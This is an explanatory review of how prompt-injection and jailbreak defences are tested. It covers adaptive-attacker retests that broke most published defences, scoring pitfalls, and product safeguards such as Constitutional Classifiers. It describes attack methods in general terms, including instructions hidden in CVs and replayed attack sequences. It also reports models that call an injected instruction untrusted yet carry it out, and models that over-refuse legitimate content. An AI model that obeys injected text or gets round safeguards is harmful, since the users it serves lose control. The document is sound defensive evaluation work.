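Jain and colleagues tested the effect of adaptation by removing the attacker's memory of earlier attempts. In three scenarios, attacking models that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles. Without that history, the same models won none of 36, with the same limit of 15 attempts. A tester who had run only the battles without memory would have calculated an upper bound of about 8% on the attacker's chance of winning a battle, but attackers with memory won 36%. Running more battles without memory would have lowered the bound without making it more relevant to attackers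 with memory.

The experiment was small, and two of the 13 wins were hardly security failures, because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Excluding those two still leaves a large difference of 11 wins to none.

In another experiment, attacks succeeded in 57% of battles when the defender started afresh each round, but in 31% when it could remember earlier rounds. The main benchmark resembles a product in which an attacker can keep opening new sessions, so it probably overstates the risk in one continuous conversation.

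### Would anyone go to so much trouble?

Few job candidates will spend a week attacking a CV filter, so a developer might reasonably object to a test that assumes they will. Nasr and colleagues, who give their attackers plenty of computing power, argue that a defence isn't secure in the way good encryption is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. That standard suits a vendor who claims to stop prompt injection. The recruiter only needs to know whether the filter withstands the attacks candidates are likely to try, and can test it with a weaker attacker.

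A test with a limited attacker is fair if the tester states the limit and the limit matches how people will use the system. If the filter passes the recruiter's test, the recruiter may say that it withstood ten tries per CV by an attacker who learned only the interview decisions. The same result would be poor evidence that the filter could protect an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day, because strangers could keep changing those pages and watching what the agent did.

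Testers can easily set the limit on rounds too low. The battles in the Jain benchmark took less than seven minutes on average, so 15 rounds is a low limit even for an impatient attacker.

A limit on the live system also doesn't stop an attacker from practising elsewhere. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 sequences of inputs that had already succeeded. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the same model and in 12% against the other two models. The 12% includes a big exception, since sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. The candidate with the screening software at home could submit a single, well-practised CV. A fair test would therefore have to allow for that practice, not just the recruiter's limit of ten.

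### Thousands of attacks, but how many ideas?

A test with many attacks can look thorough even when most of them are the same attack reworded. He et al. studied this problem in the collections of attacks that developers use to train models. They ran two attack-writing programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. They then trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that weren't in the training. The highest attack success rate was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

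That is 19 tasks out of 40, compared with 11. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the researchers picked those 40 because simple attacks already broke them on the unprotected model, so the rates don't represent ordinary use. The larger collection also did worse in two of the three other comparisons, but all three differences were only one or two tasks. This is weak evidence that a larger collection makes a model worse, but better evidence that size doesn't guarantee an improvement.

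To find out why, He and colleagues used a language model to identify the strategies in each collection and to rate, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at around 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. The researchers' own program reached about 0.6. The comparison favours their program because they trained it with a reward based on the same kind of score, but that doesn't explain why the other two stopped finding new strategies.

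Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the program could satisfy its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

The same repetition would undermine a test. Suppose the recruiter's 300 blocked attempts were 30 rewordings of each of ten tricks, and each trick's rewordings all succeed or fail together. The tester then has ten independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. A reader should therefore ask for results by technique. This is hard because, according to *AutoPI* (2026), researchers have no fixed, shared list of injection techniques for comparing attacks and defences.

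Using several attackers helps. GPT-5.4 won only 3 of 105 battles when attacking Opus, while another copy of Opus won 15. A tester who had used only GPT-5.4 would have reported an attack success rate of 2.9% instead of 14.3%. When testers have tried several methods, the highest rate usually matters most, because a real attacker can choose the method that works.

### Why people should attack too

Human attackers can try attacks that automated ones don't, partly because language models refuse to write some kinds of attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though one success among so many attempts doesn't make a model useless. CAISI also found that some models failed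 far more often than others.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the people because up to about 500 took part and the search had one run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A crowd is valuable, but hiring one person to attack a filter for an afternoon may add little.

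The success rate per submission is hard to interpret in such contests. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against a model with no added defence and 23.8% against the same model behind a filter called PromptGuard. A plausible explanation for the higher rate is that the contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting shorter versions. The filter itself is unlikely to have made the attacks easier. Whether anyone succeeded, and after how many tries, is more informative than the success rate.

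### What the testers counted as success

A person or a program has to decide whether each attack worked, and in large tests it is usually a program. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this judge is an imperfect stand-in for what the testers care about. Its mistakes add up over repeated attempts, as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, an attacker with 100 tries will appear to succeed at least once in 63% of cases, even if every reply is harmless.

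The rule for counting successful attacks can also change which model looks safest. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes when they mostly checked particular fields of the defender's answer, and 152 when they searched the whole output for forbidden content. Opus had the fewest failures under the narrower rule, 25 compared with 30 for GPT-5.4, but under the broader rule it had 48 and GPT-5.4 had 34. The narrower rule missed some real leaks, and the broader one counted cases in which the defender only repeated something the attacker had supplied.

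Programs that learn to attack can exploit a flawed scoring rule. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. The higher score revealed very little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked their reported successes by hand, and a reader should look for a similar check, at least on a sample.

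An average can also hide differences between scenarios. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending models to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70. In two scenarios that involved false claims of authority, they fell from 23 of 90 to zero, but password leaks stayed at 18 of 45.

### What the defence costs ordinary users

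A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the system do less. This is a particular problem with indirect prompt injection, because the user's request is legitimate. He and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a jailbreak, but an agent that meets an injection should ignore it and finish the user's job.

After one kind of training, the worst attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 15.0%, among the lower figures in the study. But the model completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2% before training, so some of its apparent security may have come from a reduced ability to complete tasks.

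Testers should report how often the system completes ordinary tasks, with and without the defence, and how often it completes the user's task during an attack. For a filter, they should also report the false positive rate at the same settings as the attack success rate. Otherwise a vendor could quote the attack success rate from a strict setting and the false positive rate from a lenient one.

Allowing retries can also make a defending system look more helpful than it is, because users will probably notice having to repeat a request. In a related competition, Jain and colleagues found that defending systems answered 92.9% of ordinary requests helpfully on the first attempt and 97.4% when allowed up to three. For one team, the figures were 70.8% and 89.6%.

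### Whether others can repeat the test

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *PIArena* that the lack of a common testing platform makes defences hard to compare, and that many defences first reported as effective later proved less robust. Publishing the attacks, code and scoring rules lets other people investigate why. For example, CAISI released its improvements to AgentDojo so that others could build on them.

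A test often can't be repeated exactly, because a provider can change a model without changing its name, and the same model can answer the same input differently. Attack sequences that had already succeeded against a model failed in a third of trials when they were replayed against it. One failed replication therefore doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Testers should report the model version, the settings, the date and the number of repeats, and keep the full transcripts.

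Saved transcripts also let people correct the scoring. Jain and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gave success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds, and their revised paper gives 7.9% to 16.8%. The change is small, and there is still a gap between one round and 15. A sceptical reader can use the transcripts to apply a different scoring rule and check whether the gap remains.

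## What happened when published defences were tested again

The best evidence about adaptive attackers comes from researchers who try hard to break defences that others have published. Nasr and colleagues did this with 12 defences in October 2025 and presented the results at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Each defence changes the prompt, changes the model or adds a check alongside the model. The team excluded defences that finalise an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks on them would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

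The team built three automated attackers and recruited a crowd as the fourth. The gradient attacker uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes to a text. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model trained further on the scores its attempts receive, with 32 sessions of five tries per test case. The search attacker uses a language model to improve on earlier attempts, keeps the promising ones and stops after 800 tries. The crowd was more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission but were not told whether a defence was running.

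The researchers did not test any defence against all four attackers. For each defence, they chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a defence can fail. Unless the table gives another measure, the percentages below are the share of test cases in which the attack eventually succeeded.

| Defence | What the attacker had to do | Result of the adaptive test |
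|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Hijack an agent | 95% or more for both, compared with rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks |
| RPO | Jailbreak a model | 96% (gradient attacker), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak a model | 100% |
| StruQ | Make the model output a set phrase | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Hijack an agent | 96%, compared with the developers' 2% for fixed attacks |
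| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Hijack an agent | 90%, 94% and 90% |
| PIGuard | Hijack an agent | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Evade a detector and switch the model to another job | Detector evaded every time, with over 80% accuracy on both jobs |
| MELON | Hijack an agent | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences. They followed each developer's test procedure where they could, so the 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 71% for PIGuard come from different tasks and different attackers. Their main claim is that the developers' tests were misleading. They chose the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, not at random, which limits what the failure of all 12 implies about defences nobody has retested.

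Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had tried something similar with eight defences. Two of them, prompt sandwiching and the Protect AI detector, are also among the 12. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, and the agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. Over 100 test cases, adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. (Two of the eight didn't suit the Llama agent, so the researchers tested those only on Vicuna.)

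An outsider attacking a commercial product wouldn't have that access. Still, a different team ran this study with a different method, so a defence that fails in both studies is unlikely to have failed because of a quirk in one test.

In this second study, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% against the undefended Llama agent. The rate against the defended Llama agent was over 50%, partly because the later attacks included text that a program had optimised against the model, so the rise doesn't mean that the defences weakened the agent.

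A third retest, from June 2026, found a much smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, for reasons explained below. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of the same 12 defences on two small models.

### Defences that change the prompt

Spotlighting adds markers to the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from outside text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the recruiter's CV screener would receive the instructions, then the CV, then the instructions again. RPO, which is for jailbreaks, uses a program to search for protective text that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks. The developer then adds that text to the prompt.

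The 1% figure for fixed attacks on Spotlighting may not reflect Spotlighting alone, because it comes from tests on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed attack succeeded in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting did very little on that model even before anyone adapted the attack.

People also got past these defences, with 265 successful submissions against Spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the prompt defences and those that worked without them. That fits David C's argument about tokens.

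Zhan and colleagues tested a plain warning, delimiters around outside text, sandwiching and paraphrasing. Sandwiching worked best of the first three against plain injections, but partly because it made the Vicuna agent produce unusable output more often, which prevented the agent from carrying out the user's instructions as well as the attacker's.

Paraphrasing has a model reword incoming text to scramble attack strings optimised by a program. Against the Llama agent with this defence, strings optimised without regard to the defence succeeded in 8% of cases, and strings optimised to get past the paraphraser succeeded in 54%. Both attacks used optimised strings, so comparing them measures the effect of adaptation better than the comparison with plain injections does.

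*Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025), published by the security training organisation SANS, applies automated tests to a catalogue entry, the guidelines mitigation in ATLAS, rather than to a named defence. It concludes that tests during the build stage can evaluate how well guidelines work against prompt injection.

That is a useful conclusion about testing, but it isn't an estimate of how much guidelines help. Passing a test that replayed the same injections every time would also be weak evidence of protection against attackers who adapt.

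### Training the model on attacks

StruQ trains a model to recognise the boundary between a marked instruction section and the data that follows. MetaSecAlign comes from a related line of work that trains a model to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions. Circuit Breakers is mainly a defence against jailbreaks. All three methods train the model on generated examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist attacks it hasn't seen.

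StruQ's developers had tested whether an attacker could make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its job. The reinforcement-learning attacker did this in every case. The phrase itself is harmless, but printing it means that text in the data section controlled the output, which StruQ is meant to prevent. Against Circuit Breakers, the same kind of attacker succeeded on every request tested from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

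MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues got 5% when they ran a fixed attack themselves, so the developers' figure seems to have been about right. The search attacker, however, succeeded 96% of the time. This is the most instructive of the three results because an assessor who only replicated the original test would have been falsely reassured.

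Zhan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, and adaptive attacks overcame it too. They trained the Vicuna agent on cases in which it had resisted an injection, and the success rate of plain injections fell from 56% to 12%. With adaptive attacks, the success rate was back above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image classifiers. Training a classifier on a fixed set of doctored images gave little protection against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the classifier throughout its training helped, but only against the types of attack used. This analogy doesn't demonstrate that the same is true of language models, but it gives a plausible reason why a model might score 2% on familiar attacks and 96% on new ones.

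### Filters beside the model

Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that label text as safe or an attack. Their developers trained them on harmless prompts and known jailbreaks or injections. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product, so less is public about how it works.

The search attacker could see each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Many products don't reveal the score, and an attacker without it might need more tries. But Nasr and colleagues point out that many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, especially out of context. Even with the score hidden, a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages.

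In the other study, the Protect AI detector flagged 61 of 100 plain injections. After Zhan and colleagues adapted the attack, the detector flagged one of 100 with the Vicuna agent and ten of 100 with the Llama agent.

The researchers also tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter flagged 65% of strings that a program had optimised without accounting for it, since such strings often look like gibberish. When the program had to produce more natural text, the filter flagged 1%. It flagged none of the plain injections, because the researchers had set the threshold just high enough to let them through.

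Nasr and colleagues consider filters easy to deploy and able to stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The June 2026 results from He and colleagues partly support this. In their tests of five families of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, the PromptGuard filter cut the success rates of three families, which had ranged from 25% to 46%, to practically zero. It cut the other two only from 27% to 20% and from 42% to 31%.

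Calling an attack "unsophisticated" isn't specific enough to predict whether a filter will catch it. Nasr and colleagues used a single fixed template, and PromptGuard lowered its success rate only from 30% to 26% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They may have chosen a template that PromptGuard handles badly.

Even when a filter stops an injection, the user may not get what they asked for. In the three families that PromptGuard caught, the agent completed the user's own task in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 32% to 46% without a filter. For the recruiter, that might mean a suspicious CV never receives a score. This could be acceptable if a person then reads the CV, but much less so if the candidate is dropped without anyone noticing.

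### Defences that keep a secret

Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system flags the text, because the text has presumably changed what the model was doing. The developers reported that Data Sentinel caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones.

The retest used two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether it was spam. The attacker had to evade the detector and switch the main model from one task to the other. The attack evaded the detector every time, and accuracy on both tasks exceeded 80%, about the same as for an undefended model. This accuracy measures how well the model did the task the attacker chose, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of attack success rates.

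MELON runs the agent twice. In the first run, the agent gets the user's real request, and MELON records its tool calls. In the second, MELON replaces that request with a neutral one asking the agent to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent repeats a call from the first run, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON treats the tool output as containing an injection.

MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about the neutral request. But on Llama-3.3 70B, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without being told anything about the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Secrecy added fairly little protection, and the defence provided little beyond that.

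MELON seems to have hindered the human attackers. In the one scenario where they faced it, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on succeeded without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. The success rate also fell for four of the five other model settings. Per-submission rates from this contest should be treated with caution, but the drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro is large. Attackers still produced 69 successful injections against MELON.

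### What the defences cost, and what they gained

Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the same search attacker. This makes the figures easier to compare than those in the first table, although the Protect AI row leaves out some attack tasks that were impossible with that detector in place.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed | Median tries before success |
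|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 30 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 46 |

The defences that hardly affected the agent's ordinary tasks gave almost no protection against the adaptive attacker. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks when it was running. Some of that resistance may come from blocking a lot of text, harmless or not. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep any robustness if tuned to a false positive rate that users would accept.

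The last column is more encouraging. With PIGuard, the attacker needed a median of 46 tries instead of 13, and the true difference is larger because the median excludes cases where the attacker never succeeded. The extra tries matter if the system limits the number of tries and the attacker can't practise elsewhere.

Combining defences also raised the number of tries attackers needed, but did not always lower their success rate. With PIGuard in front of Llama-3.3 70B, attacks succeeded in 61% of cases, after a median of 45 tries. With PIGuard in front of MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of the same Llama model, they succeeded in 64% of cases, after a median of 93 tries. A buyer who multiplied the failure rates of the two defences, as if they were independent, would have expected fewer attacks to succeed than with PIGuard alone.

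GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to the general failure of the defences. The fixed attack succeeded in 0% of cases on that model even with no defence, so testing with that attack alone couldn't have shown whether any defence helped. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 69% with sandwiching, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. If "broken" means an attack success rate above 50%, PIGuard and Spotlighting were not broken on this model.

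Nasr and colleagues' claim that the prompt-based defences offered no improvement over the undefended model seems too strong for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. A drop of 28 percentage points in attack success over 80 cases is hard to attribute to chance, although they ran the search only once per case and found that runs vary a lot. They believe a bigger budwould achieve a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini as well, and they may well be right, but they didn't test it.

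### Why a later study found a smaller gap

He et al. tested Spotlighting, sandwiching, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Data Sentinel, MELON and MetaSecAlign. For each defence, they took the most successful of five fixed attacks and the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the success rates of these attacks averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. These are large increases, but much smaller than the jump from 2% to 96%.

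The adaptive attacks added less partly because the static success rate was already higher. The static test took the worst of five fixed attacks, which is tougher than using one template, and that attack succeeded against Spotlighting in 45.7% of cases.

The adaptive attacks also seem to have been weaker. Even against Qwen3-4B with no defence, the best one succeeded in only 57.5% of cases, whereas the search attacker in the earlier study reached 100% against two undefended models. Four of the six attackers used small language models, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks in their search.

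The search attacker also had fewer tries, 200 instead of 800. This probably matters less than it seems, since the earlier search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries.

Weak attackers look like a better explanation than small models being unable to carry out the attacker's task. Qwen3-4B completed 62% of ordinary tasks without a defence. Llama-3.3 70B completed only 57% in the earlier study, and the search attacker still hijacked it in every case. However, nobody has tested this explanation by running the stronger search on the small models.

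The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks covered only 40 because they were expensive to run. The researchers chose those 40 from cases in which simple attacks had already worked on the undefended model. Such cases are easier to attack than average, so the gap might have been even smaller on a matched set.

Comparing the seven defences with no defence on the same cases is a fairer test. The worst fixed attack succeeded 46.2% of the time with no defence and 21.7% on average with one, a reduction of about half. For adaptive attacks, the figures were 57.5% and 41.8%, a reduction of about a quarter. The defences therefore lost around half their benefit when the attacker adapted, even when the attacker was fairly weak.

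The defences also differed more than the averages suggest. PromptGuard's worst case was 57.5%, the same as having no defence, while MetaSecAlign's was 25%. On this evidence, MetaSecAlign is a real obstacle to a modest attacker, though a strong one can defeat it almost every time.

### A new defence in the same test

He and colleagues built their own defence, RETA, around the user's request because an attacker can't change it. RETA trains the model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from that request. The other seven defences mostly check whether outside text looks or behaves like an injection, and an attacker can change how the text looks.

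In the first stage of training, an attacking program collects injections that work on the undefended model and earns an extra reward for strategies unlike those it has already found. In the second stage, the defending model trains against this collection. It earns separate rewards for not completing the attacker's task, for completing the user's task and for reasoning properly about whether its actions fit the request.

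RETA did far better than the other defences on Qwen3-4B. It failed in 7 of 240 attacked runs (2.9%) across all six adaptive attacks, compared with 30 (12.5%) for MetaSecAlign and 77 (32.1%) with no defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, RETA barely outperformed MetaSecAlign, with 9 failures compared with 12. The test tasks differed from the training tasks, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In the 40 Qwen3-4B cases, the search attacker succeeded 23 times against the undefended model, 20 times against a version trained only on fixed attacks, 7 times against one trained on the varied collection, and 3 times against the full method, which adds the reasoning check. This is some of the best evidence so far that training fails when the attacks in it are too narrow. But there were only 40 cases, and even if they were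 a random sample, 3 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%.

The weakness of the attacks is a bigger reason for caution. The search attacker in this study follows the design that Nasr and colleagues used, but its success rate against MetaSecAlign was only 25%, compared with 96% in the original study on a much larger model. RETA's developers used the same relatively weak test to measure its low attack success rates. MetaSecAlign's 2% rate also looked convincing before outsiders attacked it.

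RETA also has drawbacks. With RETA, the Qwen3-4B agent completed 60.8% of tasks on clean inputs, close to the 61.9% it completed without a defence. But under adaptive attack, it completed the user's task in 55.8% of runs, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which simulate a workplace chat, the average time per task rose from 3.5 to 9.4 seconds.

Some of the lost tasks failed because the model was too cautious and refused to use outside information that the user's request depended on. In some of the security failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out anyway. He et al. attribute this to the rewards, which never directly checked whether each action matched the reasoning before it.

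## What tests show about safeguards in current products

Most of the defences in those retests were research methods whose inventors had limited means to test them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can retrain a model, monitor how customers use it, fix it after release and pay people to attack it for months. They have generally tested their safeguards more thoroughly than those inventors did. How much protection the tests demonstrate depends heavily on who attacked and how many attempts they had.

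### Several safeguards at once

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes combining the model's own training with safeguards that block requests and monitoring for misuse. Training comes first, because a model that refuses a harmful request leaves less for the other layers to catch.

Classifiers filter prompts and replies. According to *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag prompts on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. The system then either refuses or passes the prompt to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who fools Opus 4.8 gets only the help that model can give.

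Developers can also restrict or close accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If a jailbreak took 400 tries to find and a developer closed any account after 20 suspicious messages, an attacker would need 20 accounts. That would probably stop a casual attacker, but would only inconvenience a criminal group.

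Closing accounts helps much less against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker may not have one. If a job candidate hides an instruction in a CV, the suspicious activity appears in the recruiter's account, and closing that account would punish the victim.

The last layer is fixing weaknesses as they are found. Google says it continuously searches for new injection attacks on Workspace, its office software, so that it can update its defences. OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work on new models. These tests are static, so passing them shows only that the developer has blocked the old jailbreaks.

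To interpret a test result, readers need to know which safeguards were active. OpenAI ran its published jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers that protect ChatGPT, so the results probably understate how hard the product is to attack.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented product safeguard against jailbreaks is a pair of classifiers from Anthropic, one that reads prompts and one that reads replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what content is harmful and what is permissible. The reply classifier runs while the model is writing, so it can stop an answer partway through. The developer can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating more examples.

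The reply classifier was weak because it judged each reply in isolation. "Yes, but double the second amount" could be harmless cooking advice or part of dangerous instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore describes a classifier that judges each reply together with the conversation before it. To save computing power, light classifiers screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. The new system also uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect warning signs in the model's internal calculations.

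The new system needs a fortieth of the computing power of the team's baseline, a single classifier that reads whole exchanges. If the baseline added 50% to the computing power needed to run the model, for example, the new system would add 1.25%. The one-fortieth figure is relative to this baseline, not to the 2025 system or to a model without classifiers.

It refused 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of harmless requests wrongly refused is probably lower. Outsiders would struggle to measure a rate this low because they don't have a developer's supply of real requests.

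Perez and Sharma report that in over 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

The threshold is high for the attacker, since someone who extracted seven detailed answers would still have failed. That makes sense in a test for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across many harmful requests, because a person with a dangerous project usually needs more than one answer. The threshold is less reassuring where a single answer could do serious damage.

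An outside test that counted individual requests got a worse result for one of Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three judge models rechecked every apparent success. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, but the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8.

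This is consistent with Perez and Sharma. A model can comply with one request in nine even if no single technique works on all eight of a tester's questions. The ten categories may also include many subjects that Anthropic's classifiers aren't meant to cover.

The form of the attack can change which model looks safest. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested models with both single messages and longer conversations. The combined results ranked the models differently from either test alone.

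### Why a safeguard that always fails can still help

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that they found one in every system they tested. But for biological misuse, the search took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. According to Computer Weekly, the time rose from minutes to several hours across model generations.

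If a model counts as "broken" once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, both models were broken, and that label hides the improvement. Yet the improvement could prevent a lot of misuse, since attackers differ in how long they will persist. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and all of them would spend ten minutes trying, but only 100 would spend more than an hour. All 1,000 could find a jailbreak that takes ten minutes. If it takes 40 times as long, or nearly seven hours, at most 100 will find it, even if all 1,000 are as skilled as the institute's experts.

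The extra hours also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker's account. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly accepts that no model is completely immune to prompt injection and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

The fortyfold figure is limited evidence. It compares two models on one kind of misuse, and UK AISI says the effort is rising only for certain models and categories of request. With so few searches, one lucky guess could change the ratio a lot.

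Sharing jailbreaks is a bigger problem. The first person may need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, but if they post it online, the next person needs only a few minutes. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore protects the model only until someone publishes one, unless the developer repairs the model quickly.

Expert time may also stop being the main obstacle to breaking safeguards. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers on indirect prompt injection against an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. These attacks differed in kind from the institute's jailbreaks, but the result suggests that a safeguard that takes an expert a day to break could soon be broken by somebody else for a modest computing bill.

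### Prompt injection figures from the developers

Safeguards against prompt injection need separate evidence, because a classifier built to detect dangerous biology won't detect an instruction in a CV to give it a high score. Developers publish much of this evidence in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests.

Several of them use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in hijacking agents. Contestants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, as Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. OpenAI's version of the benchmark contains 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026. The figures below for Claude models come from The Decoder's report on the Claude Opus 5 card. The Gemini figure comes from Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, as cited in *Scaling Adaptive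 Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Tries allowed | Attack success rate on Gray Swan attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Recent Gemini models | Not stated | Below 1% |

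The improvement within each company is impressive. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because the companies may have used different benchmark versions and settings. More importantly, replaying attacks from a contest is a static test, because the attackers adapted to the models in the contest, not to the model a developer tests months later.

Some of the developers' other tests use attackers that adapt. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised Anthropic's June card, reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. How strong this result is depends on what the 0.41% measures. Fable 5 did extremely well if it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. But if it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, an attacker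 who used all 200 would succeed about 56% of the time.

OpenAI reports that in its GPT-Red tests, the share of queries in which the model resisted indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so attacks now succeed in 0.21% of queries. If queries were independent, an attacker who made 150 of them would have about a 27% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so this isn't a forecast, but it illustrates why a 99.79% resistance rate doesn't mean the problem is solved.

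The figure also applies only to Astra, the most capable of the GPT-6 models. Bao (2026), a Chinese-language report on OpenAI's GPT-6 results, gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT customers received in October, and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, which free users received. If the tests were the same, attacks on Luna succeeded 20 times as often as attacks on Astra.

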